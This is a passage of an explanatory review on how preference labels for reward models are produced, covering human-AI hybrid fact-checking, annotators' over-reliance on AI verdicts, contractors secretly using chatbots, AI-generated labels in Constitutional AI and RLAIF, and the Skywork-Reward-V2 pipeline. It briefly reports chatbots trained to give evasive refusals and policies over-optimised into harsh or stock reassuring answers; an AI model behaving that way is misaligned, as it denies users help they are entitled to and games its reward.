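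On those totals, a developer would have no reason to employ the annotators. But the checker's accuracy fell steeply where its confidence was low, and people's accuracy fell less. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the checker scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers therefore kept the checker's verdict on every sentence above 0.62 and used the human vote on the rest. This is a simple form of hybrid labelling, in which a rule predicts who will judge an item better. The gain in overall accuracy is

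share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on those items)

The 280 sentences make up 14.6% of the set, so the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points. This raises the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. People's accuracy on the other sentences doesn't affect the gain, so annotators who are worse than the AI on average can still improve the labels, as long as the developer can tell where they are better.

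In a later round, annotators saw the checker's search results and quotations for the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote reached 84.5%. By the same formula, the gain is 0.146 × 24.0, or 3.5 points, which gives 91.2%, close to the reported 91.3%.

Based on the same figures, even faultless annotators would raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5% under this rule. The checker made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences where the checker was confident, which no person reviews. A reward model trained on the hybrid labels would inherit these mistakes.

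The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the result a little. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave higher accuracy than the checker alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### The same evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find out what annotators should see. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the checker's output: the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning about each claim, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw a debate, which consisted of two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Annotators saw several on-screen warnings that the information could mislead them.

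These are the accuracies of individual annotators on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups:

| Help shown | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The researchers don't state the 45%, but it follows from the other two figures in the row, since the checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

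Showing annotators the checker's reasoning and verdict produced the largest gain in accuracy when the checker was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The loss is due to over-reliance, but the same group can also under-rely on help, rejecting or ignoring it when it is sound. Annotators who saw a correct verdict with all its supporting reasoning still contradicted it about 14% of the time.

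In the table, a verdict raises annotators' accuracy by about 15 points on sentences where the checker is right and lowers it by about 16 where the checker is wrong, so it helps overall only if the checker is right more than about 53% of the time. At 60.5%, the net gain is 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A verdict would look very useful on sentences where the checker is right more than nine times in ten, but a developer doesn't need people for those sentences. An assistant that does well on the full set may therefore be the wrong one for the cases that people actually get.

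Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict, or only the quotations and reasoning, helped annotators when the checker was right. Both seemed to hurt a little when it was wrong, but the effects were not statistically significant. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference.

The quotations may have done no harm because a checker can find the right pages and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An annotator who reads the quotations might still reach the right conclusion, but has less reason to read them after seeing the checker's conclusion.

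The evidence that quotations help is much weaker than the evidence that a wrong verdict with reasoning does harm. Quotations were the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with nine independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. They significantly outperformed only two of the other kinds, the debate and the verdict with confidence. In a repeat of the comparison with annotators who could double their pay by reaching 80% accuracy, quotations again beat no help (72.4% to 68.9%), but the difference was not significant. The harm from a wrong verdict with reasoning was large (p < 0.001) and appeared again among these annotators.

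Annotators took longer per sentence with every form of help than with none, and longest with bare search results, which gave them the most to read. Adding quotations makes annotators more accurate but slower.

### Two opposed arguments

Showing annotators a debate prevented over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate. In a debate, one AI argues that a sentence is accurate and another argues that it isn't, so neither verdict carries special authority and the annotator should have to weigh the reasons. Annotators who saw the debate scored 64.9%, against 67.3% without help, a difference that could be chance. They did no better than the unassisted group even when the checker's own verdict was right, most likely because many of them ignored the arguments.

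Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their debate was weak. They had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the debate gave annotators about twice as much text as the next longest form of help. It also had only one round, so neither side could answer the other.

In the earlier research that they review, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a passage that only the debaters could read. Without that advantage, judges gained little, even with extra rounds. An annotator who can search the web is closer to the second situation, which may limit how much debate can help. Debate might help more with questions that an annotator can't look up, but this experiment can't show that.

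### Practice replaces the assistant

Practice explains part of the 91.3% total. The researchers opened that round to annotators from all the earlier rounds, and compared its result with a vote from the first round, when the annotators were new to the task.

In a later wave, annotators from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, higher than newcomers had scored with quotations. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

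The hybrid totals in this wave were 90.3% with unassisted people, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full output. Practice alone had therefore raised the total halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though each sentence now had fewer votes (3.6 on average). Experienced annotators probably find the relevant pages themselves, so they learn little from the quotations, but a verdict can still lead them to a wrong answer.

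Annotators who work for an AI developer for months resemble the practised group more than the newcomers. The developer may therefore do better to invest in training them than in an assistant, and an assistant that helped in a pilot study may need another test a few months later.

The study covers one task and one checker, built on a model from 2024. A better checker would leave fewer sentences for people to check, and people might not be more accurate than the checker on those. The researchers did not train a reward model on the improved labels. The one they trained was used only to choose which of the checker's outputs annotators would see. The study therefore measured only the accuracy of labels, and it is still unknown whether the improved labels would lead to a better reward model or policy.

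### Why the better partner matters

Fact-checking fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

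Studies of annotation tools often report only how accurate annotators are with and without the assistant. An assistant that raises their accuracy from 75% to 82% can look like a success even if its own labels would have been 88% accurate. For label quality, the relevant comparison is between assisted annotators and the assistant alone, unless the developer needs a person's judgement for another reason.

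When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

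Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well also know when to distrust a suggestion. The figures from the DeepMind study show how much this ability matters. On the 280 doubtful sentences, about 17% of the time an unassisted annotator is wrong and the checker is right, and about 24% of the time the reverse is true. Seeing the checker's verdict could change the result in these cases. To become more accurate, annotators must be at least 1.4 times as likely to give way when the checker is right as when it is wrong, so giving way at random makes them less accurate.

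Hybrid labelling is more likely to help because it gives people only the items they judge better than the AI does. Almost none of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with an effect size of 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 effects, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The estimates need some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.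 Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants, which is not encouraging, since labels usually come from crowdworkers.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 result, may explain some of the variation. It finds that explanations were associated with better teamwork when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. This finding is tentative because it compares different experiments, but it makes sense that people can't learn when to trust an explanation without finding out whether they were right.

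### Reviewing suggested labels

Developers often save money by having a model fill in a label for an annotator to accept or correct, so the annotator sees the model's verdict from the start. In the DeepMind study, a wrong verdict significantly reduced annotators' accuracy when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it was shown alone.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement on 2,784 online annotators. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect greenhouse gas emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They varied the conditions in the first three tables and measured performance on the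 other seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Half of the annotators had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, but the two groups were about equally accurate after the researchers adjusted for differences between annotators.

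That change still matters for training data. An annotator who wrongly rejects a good suggestion makes their own mistake, which others may well not repeat, but all the annotators who see the same bad suggestion may accept it and put the model's mistake into the labels.

Annotators caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Review by people with little expertise thus removes the obvious mistakes and leaves many of the conceptual ones. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors editing CriticGPT's comments left in some of the bugs it had invented.

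Annotators' attitudes to AI and automation predicted their performance better than age or sex did. Among the 1,230 annotators surveyed a week before the task, those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate. Annotators who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half. This is only a correlation, but a developer could test whether sceptical annotators are better at reviewing AI suggestions.

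The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether suggestions raise or lower accuracy overall. But a seemingly minor choice, such as whether a correction takes an extra step, shifted the balance between the two faults.

### Making annotators less trusting

The simplest remedies for over-reliance have done little. Annotators in the DeepMind study over-relied on the AI despite plenty of warnings, and a bonus didn't reduce their over-reliance. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference. The researchers also tried to shape annotators' trust by making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong, but this didn't change how annotators treated later suggestions.

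Another remedy is to make annotators record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing. People often accept advice because checking it is tiring, and annotators who decide first have already done some of that work. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

However, people who have committed to an answer may also resist good advice. Suppose judging first halved the influence of the verdict in the table above, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The 15-point gain would shrink to about 7 and the 16-point loss to about 8. Over the 280 sentences, the net benefit would fall from 2.4 points to 1.2. A remedy that reduces the influence of right and wrong verdicts equally only moves annotators back towards working alone. To improve on both working alone and seeing the verdict first, it has to reduce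 the influence of wrong verdicts more than that of right ones.

Other remedies have the same problem. Explanations that argue for each answer have reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments but increased under-reliance, much as the debate did here. Showing people the AI's work step by step can also make them less willing to accept it when it is right.

Some under-reliance on the AI may be acceptable when the labels are for training. If annotators overrule the AI's correct verdicts on different items, a majority vote corrects most of the resulting errors, but it doesn't help when they accept the same wrong verdict. If two sets of labels are equally accurate, the set with fewer shared errors is therefore safer.

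Having annotators judge before they see the AI's advice also lets the developer compare their opinions before and after it. On items with a reference label, the developer can count how many changes went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and stop showing the AI's verdict where the second number is larger. Outcome feedback to annotators also needs reference labels, so the same carefully checked items could be used for both. Judging first and giving outcome feedback both take time, and most developers brought in an assistant to save time.

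### Help that nobody authorised

Everything so far assumes that the developer decides what help annotators get. In practice, annotators can open a chatbot in another window.

Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that contractors who rate and write material for OpenAI have lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. He spoke to three unnamed contractors and obtained internal documents. One contractor said they saw this "all the time" and that supervisors had caught a great many people among thousands of workers. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies some of these contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

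Catching contractors who use AI is hard. According to one of the documents, reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they have to look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously quick work. A preference label contains no wording or punctuation, so if a contractor only picks the better answer, speed would be about the only clue.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence") relays similar interviews from New Scientist. One worker said that only careless people get caught using AI, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. The same worker blamed this on low pay and projects that end without warning. Another first used AI to make sure her work followed the guidelines, because she was afraid of losing her income, and later ran everything through it.

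These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people. They show that the practice exists on projects meant to collect human judgement, but neither report gives a rate, so it is unclear how much of the data is affected.

Public discussion of the problem tends to focus on model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on text that other models wrote. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, quoted in HuffPost Greece, thinks this is probably not happening in practice, because even a 10% share of human data guards against it. Preference labels have a different problem, which can arise long before a model collapses. Developers combine several annotators' votes on the assumption that the annotators make mistakes independently, which is false when they consult the same chatbot.

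As before, five annotators who each err independently 20% of the time produce a wrong majority on about 6% of pairs. If each annotator instead copies the same popular chatbot 40% of the time, and the chatbot always prefers the wrong answer on the same 20% of pairs, each annotator is still wrong 20% of the time overall. But an annotator's chance of error rises to 52% on the pairs the chatbot gets wrong and falls to 12% on the others. The majority is then wrong on about 12% of pairs, twice as many as when the annotators err independently.

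The usual checks would not reveal this, because individual accuracy hasn't changed and agreement between two annotators has risen from 68% to 73%. Adding more annotators would help less and less. A very large panel whose members made independent errors would be right on almost every pair, but a panel influenced by the chatbot would adopt the chatbot's opinion wherever the chatbot is wrong, so its error rate would approach 20%.

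The same reasoning applies to authorised suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among annotators can overstate quality when they all saw the same suggested labels, and cite earlier evidence that people's errors are more systematic when they work with suggestions than when they work alone. The difference is that a developer who supplies the suggestions knows which model produced them and can measure its mistakes.

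A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Random choices are ordinary noise, which more labels can overcome. Someone who always picks the worse answer cancels out one reliable annotator's vote, but the overall vote can still be right as long as saboteurs are few. Copied answers are harder to deal with because the people who submit them look like good annotators.

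A developer could look for annotators who copy a chatbot's answers by mixing in pairs that popular chatbots get wrong and that have carefully checked reference labels. Annotators working alone would also make some mistakes on these pairs, but repeatedly making the same mistakes as one chatbot would suggest copying. Experiments on AI assistance need a similar check, because an "unassisted" group recruited online may include people who use their own AI assistant.

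## Dividing preference labels between people and models

Many developers now openly let a model pick the better answer, as the contractors who used a chatbot did secretly. A preference label from a model is called an AI label. It costs far less than a label from a person, so developers have to decide which labels, if any, still need a person.

### How a model produces a label

The usual procedure is close to the one Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, and ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" without having the model write anything. They then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one. If the model gives 0.45 to "1" and 0.30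 to "2", the label is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second.

A label of this kind is called soft, because it expresses a degree of preference. If s is the label for answer A and d is the difference in reward between A and B, the loss for the pair is

−s log σ(d) − (1 − s) log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = s. A label of 0.6 therefore pulls the reward difference towards 0.41, and a label of 0.98 pulls it towards 3.89. A single human choice counts as 0 or 1, so the reward model has to work out the strength of a preference from many similar pairs.

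Models also favour answers based on their position in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore averaged the scores from both orders. If the model gives A a score of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. If the scores depend only on position and A gets 0.95 and then 0.05, the label is 0.5, which wrongly treats the answers as equally good but doesn't favour the worse one.

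Asking the model to explain its reasoning before it chooses can increase its agreement with human labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%, and more detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Developers can also sample several explanations and average the results or take a vote, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checker, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement.

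### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the first large experiment with AI labels, using them to make a chatbot less harmful. They started with a helpful chatbot that would also answer dangerous questions. It criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two answers to each prompt in a large set designed to provoke harmful replies, and another model chose between the two.

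Each choice was a multiple-choice question that included one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. These questions produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model.

People can read and debate 16 principles, but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize the preferences in them. A developer who changes the principles can also relabel everything using a model, without hiring anyone. Bai and colleagues did this informally by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and accusatory answers.

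When the labelling model reasoned first, its explanation usually ended in a verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers moved every label into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the formula above, no pair then calls for a reward difference larger than 0.41, so the labels mostly indicate which answer is better and hardly ever by how much. Even so, a policy trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurance, telling people who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

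Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than ones trained on human harmlessness labels. But the comparison was uneven. The human labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless answer and so often rewarded evasive refusals. Bai and colleagues told the new evaluators to prefer answers that explained their objections, and wanted the policy trained on AI labels to give such answers. The result therefore shows the value of being able to relabel to a new standard, but it doesn't show that the model judges harm better than people given the same instructions.

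### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took existing sets of answer pairs with human labels, had the largest PaLM 2 label the same pairs, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. They then trained a small policy against each reward model. Human evaluators compared the policies' answers, or rated them as harmless or harmful:

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
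|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| Policy preferred to its starting model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Policy preferred to its starting model, helpfulness | 64% | 63% |
| Policy's answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels in every case, but the policies trained with them were about equally good on two tasks and better on the third. One likely reason is that the accuracy test used held-out labels from the same human datasets. A reward model trained on those annotators' choices can score well partly by learning their habits, and learning those habits doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

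Errors in AI labels may also cancel out during training. The smallest PaLM 2 labeller agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summaries, yet evaluators preferred a policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. The figure for the largest labeller was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If many of the small model's mistakes came from the order in which it saw the two summaries, averaging its labels over both orders would have reduced them before the reward model was trained.

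The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human labels for summaries brought no improvement. The researchers also replaced the reward model with the small PaLM 2, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the small PaLM 2's labels. This may be because a reward model trained on old answers goes out of date as the policy changes.

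These results reach the third of the four levels of evidence, since they measure the policy as well as the labels. They don't reach the fourth, because Lee and colleagues did not optimise further to see when each policy would break down. Summaries of Reddit posts are also easy to judge. The 78% agreement is higher than the 73–77% that earlier researchers estimated for people, but it covers only the pairs on which annotators had expressed high confidence, which ought to be easier.

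### How far AI labels have replaced human ones

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) describes training reward models on a larger language model's preferences as "a standard practice" and attributes this to the cost and difficulty of getting good human labels for complex tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, reports that AI labels can match human labels on summaries and dialogue, but that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

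Companies also still pay for human judgements. Cai and Li (2025) write in *Users as Annotators* that the major developers employ teams of full-time annotators, and the contractors who spoke to Cox were doing this work for OpenAI. None of these accounts gives the share of labels that people produce. AI labels are clearly routine in published research on reward models, but it is much less certain how far they have replaced people inside the largest companies.

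### Learning which items to give to people

If a developer can afford human labels for only some of the items, it makes sense to use them where they help most. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences the AI was unsure about, to try to make the labels as accurate as possible. But equally accurate labels can differ in how useful they are for training a reward model, so another approach is to learn from experience which human labels improve the model.

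The developer first collects both a human and an AI label for a few thousand pairs. The next step is to make many different mixes, using the human label for some pairs and the AI label for the rest, and train a reward model on each mix. A second, simpler model then learns to predict a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pair that had human labels. In the simplest version,

predicted score = baseline + sum of (weight of each kind × number of human labels of that kind)

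When new pairs arrive, the developer has people label the kinds with the largest weights until the money runs out. Suppose a thousand human labels add 0.5 points on medical questions, add nothing on arithmetic and subtract 0.1 on pairs of nearly identical answers, where people mostly guess. The developer should then use all the human labels on medical questions, as long as there are some left to label and the benefit stays the same.

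A human label can only help where it differs from the AI label. If the two agree on 75% of pairs, having people label 1,000 random pairs changes about 250 labels. A rule that selects pairs where the two disagree half the time changes about 500 for the same money, though some of those changes will be for the worse.

The main expense is training a reward model for each mix, which provides only one data point. Random differences between training runs can also hide the effect of a few hundred labels. Because the predictor learns to raise a benchmark score, it will undervalue human labels for anything the benchmark leaves out.

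Human labels can also correct the AI labels. The statistical review describes work by Xia and colleagues (2026) on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data, with guarantees about recovering people's preferences. Suppose a labelling model adds a bonus of 1.5 to the reward for confident answers. A developer with human and AI labels for a random sample of pairs could estimate the bonus and subtract it everywhere. This only works for biases that the developer thinks to look for. The sample also has to be random, because a routing rule gives people unusual items, and the AI's error rate on those is a poor guide to its error rate on the rest.

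### Gold and silver labels

In the pipeline behind Skywork-Reward-V2, people do a small share of the labelling, and their labels guide the rest. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million answer pairs from more than 40 public collections. In over 99% of the data, language models had written the prompts, the answers or both. Most pairs already had labels, but many of these labels were unreliable.

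The first stage covered about a million pairs, in eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer should have, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Annotators correct these notes and choose the better answer, following a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. If they can't decide, they discard the pair. The results are the "gold" labels.
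3. The researchers train a reward model on AI labels, which they call "silver", and test it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, a search finds similar pairs that nobody has checked. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label, the search returns up to 8 pairs when p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair at p = 0.6 brings in four others, and one at p = 0.95 brings in only one.
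5. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each model votes several times, and the pipeline then combines the votes of the different models. These silver labels go into the next round of training.

The search in step 4 directs the AI labelling to where the reward model is weak, but Liu and colleagues had their human annotators start with objective and uncontroversial pairs. Jain and colleagues, in contrast, gave people the doubtful cases. Starting with clear pairs makes sense if gold labels are to serve as examples, because a doubtful example would mislead the language models on every similar pair.

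The second stage covered the remaining pairs and involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone. They kept a pair if this gold reward model agreed with its existing label and either the main reward model or the language models did too. Across both stages, they kept 26 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for about nine months. The total was roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At the same pace, labelling all 26 million pairs by hand would have taken over 160 years.

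The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks with 8 billion parameters, while the previous best open reward model averaged 73.8 with 70 billion. Adding pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards. Liu and colleagues did not check the reversed labels further and warn that some may be noisy.

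### Which parts of the pipeline helped

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial set did not improve the reward model, while a filtered set of about 290,000 pairs was enough to beat the previous best.

To see what people contributed, Liu and colleagues varied the labelling in the first round. AI labels without human examples added only 0.1 points to the reward model's average benchmark score, which could easily be chance. Showing the language models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points, and human labelling produced the largest gain.

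But that gain was 3.2 points when annotators had search engines, AI tools and a strict procedure, and only 0.4 points, which is within the noise, when they had no help. The results suggest that people with good tools and a strict procedure label better than unaided people or unaided models, but they don't establish that unaided people label better than unaided models.

Even that calls for caution. The researchers tested only the first of eight rounds, because repeating the full pipeline would have taken too long. Some of them also worked as annotators. They knew the project and had a stake in it, so another team might get less out of the same protocol. The comparisons measured only benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the AI labels did badly partly because the labelling models were too weak. They couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale,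 and newer models may do better.

They also relabelled the gold pairs in different ways and measured how often each method reproduced the gold label:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

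Language models with human guidance seem to beat people working alone, particularly on objective questions. However, people using AI tools made the gold labels, following written guidance that AI models had drafted. The best methods in the table use the same guidance, or examples from the same gold collection, so they would match the gold labels more often even if those labels contained mistakes.

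### The case for and against replacing people

One argument for using fewer human labels is that people are slow and disagree with one another, and few can judge an advanced proof or a long program. After months of labelling, Liu and colleagues concluded that language models were more efficient and more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding. On many pairs, annotators without expert knowledge could not tell which answer was better, and a model with search tools was the only option the team could afford.

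However, a model labels every pair with the same biases, so collecting more of its labels won't average them out. Voting between models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues found strong biases of this kind in their AI labels, especially on questions that had no single right answer or required outside knowledge.

One common bias is toward style. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o label 10,000 answer pairs and trained a small reward model on its choices in the standard way. They tested it on RM-Bench, whose hardest comparisons set a correct answer against a wrong one with better presentation. On these, the reward model chose the correct answer only 13.6% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. A reward model trained on an existing public dataset, which included some human labels, scored 43.2%. The two datasets also contained different answers,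 so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone, but both reward models chose the better-presented wrong answer more often than the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by having GPT-4o improve the worse answer while changing as little as possible. In their example, the task is to get the last item of a list in Python. The wrong answer uses L[0], and the corrected answer is identical except that it uses L[-1]. Since the two have the same length and tone, the reward model has to learn from the correction itself. Together with two other training changes, this raised the score on the hardest comparisons to 32.2% without any human labels, though that is still below chance.

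A developer who relies on AI labels still has to check whether they are right. Another model can check them, but then somebody has to check that model, and so on. Human labels can end this chain of checks only if people reach their conclusions without relying on a model. Suppose a labelling model is wrong on 20% of pairs, and the developer tests it against annotators who consult a similar model that makes the same mistakes. If the annotators accept half of those mistakes and make none of their own, the test will show an error rate of only 10%, because the mistakes they accepted will count as correct labels.

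This is a problem for gold labels like those in Skywork-Reward-V2, because annotators made them with help from language models in the same families that produced the silver labels. That help made the gold labels more useful for training but less independent as a test. A developer could reserve a small set of pairs for testing, with labels from experts who use other sources or with answers that a program can verify.

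### What only the user knows

Only the person who asked a question knows some of what makes an answer good. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI judges often fail to recognise the improvements that come from this information.

They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways, making 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command that should have deleted only inactive accounts now deleted all of them. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a comment explaining what was wrong and once without. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, and either chose one or declared a tie.

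The researchers looked at cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, so the judge should have chosen it. The judge did so in 54.6% of 205 cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, and in 80.9% of 574 cases when Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, wrote them. They repeated the test on real conversations in which users had complained about an answer, and the judge chose the revision that dealt with the complaint in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as failures, so the judge may not have preferred the faulty revision in all the other cases.

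The title claims more than this. When the judge compared damaged answers with the originals, and nothing else differed, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of damage, so it could usually see the fault. It missed faults after a revision had changed many things at once, and the researchers found that it gave too much weight to changes in style. Pairs with minimal differences, like those of Zhou and colleagues, might therefore help AI labellers, but a model can only build such a pair if it has already found the fault.

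Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether models have trouble judging the same faults they have trouble fixing. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the answer without a comment, but 72.2% on questions where it had needed one. This fits the idea that a model has the same blind spots when it writes and when it judges, which would make it a poor source of labels for its own training. The gap could also mean that some faults are harder for everyone. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to check whether unrelated models or people did better on the same questions.

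The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from the damaged answers. An AI judge decided which revisions had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human checkers on Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.24 for real conversations, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the feedback, so they expect that the missing information would matter in training but haven't tested this.

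The study also doesn't show that paid annotators would do better. The researchers tried having people compare pairs of revisions, but the task was too hard because the answers were so long and the topics so varied. An annotator reading a stranger's conversation has much the same problem as the AI judge. The user has an advantage over both because they know why they asked the question and may have tried the answer and seen it fail.

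Chatbots already collect some of this information by occasionally showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. The trouble is that users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the developer can't slip in test questions with known answers. Cai and Li propose a way to find the careful ones. The two answers come from different models, one known to be better. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the better model's answer, they assume that a given user chooses it with probability

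½ + η(p − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. This is the same as the earlier formula for random mistakes, with η in place of 1 − 2e. An algorithm estimates η from each user's history, and the developer trains only on the labels of attentive users. In their experiments, Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models trained on the labels.

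The method needs a long history for each user. If the better model wins 70% of the time, then over 100 choices a careful user should pick it about 70 times and a careless one about 50, a clear difference. After ten choices, the expected counts are seven and five, and chance could easily reverse them.

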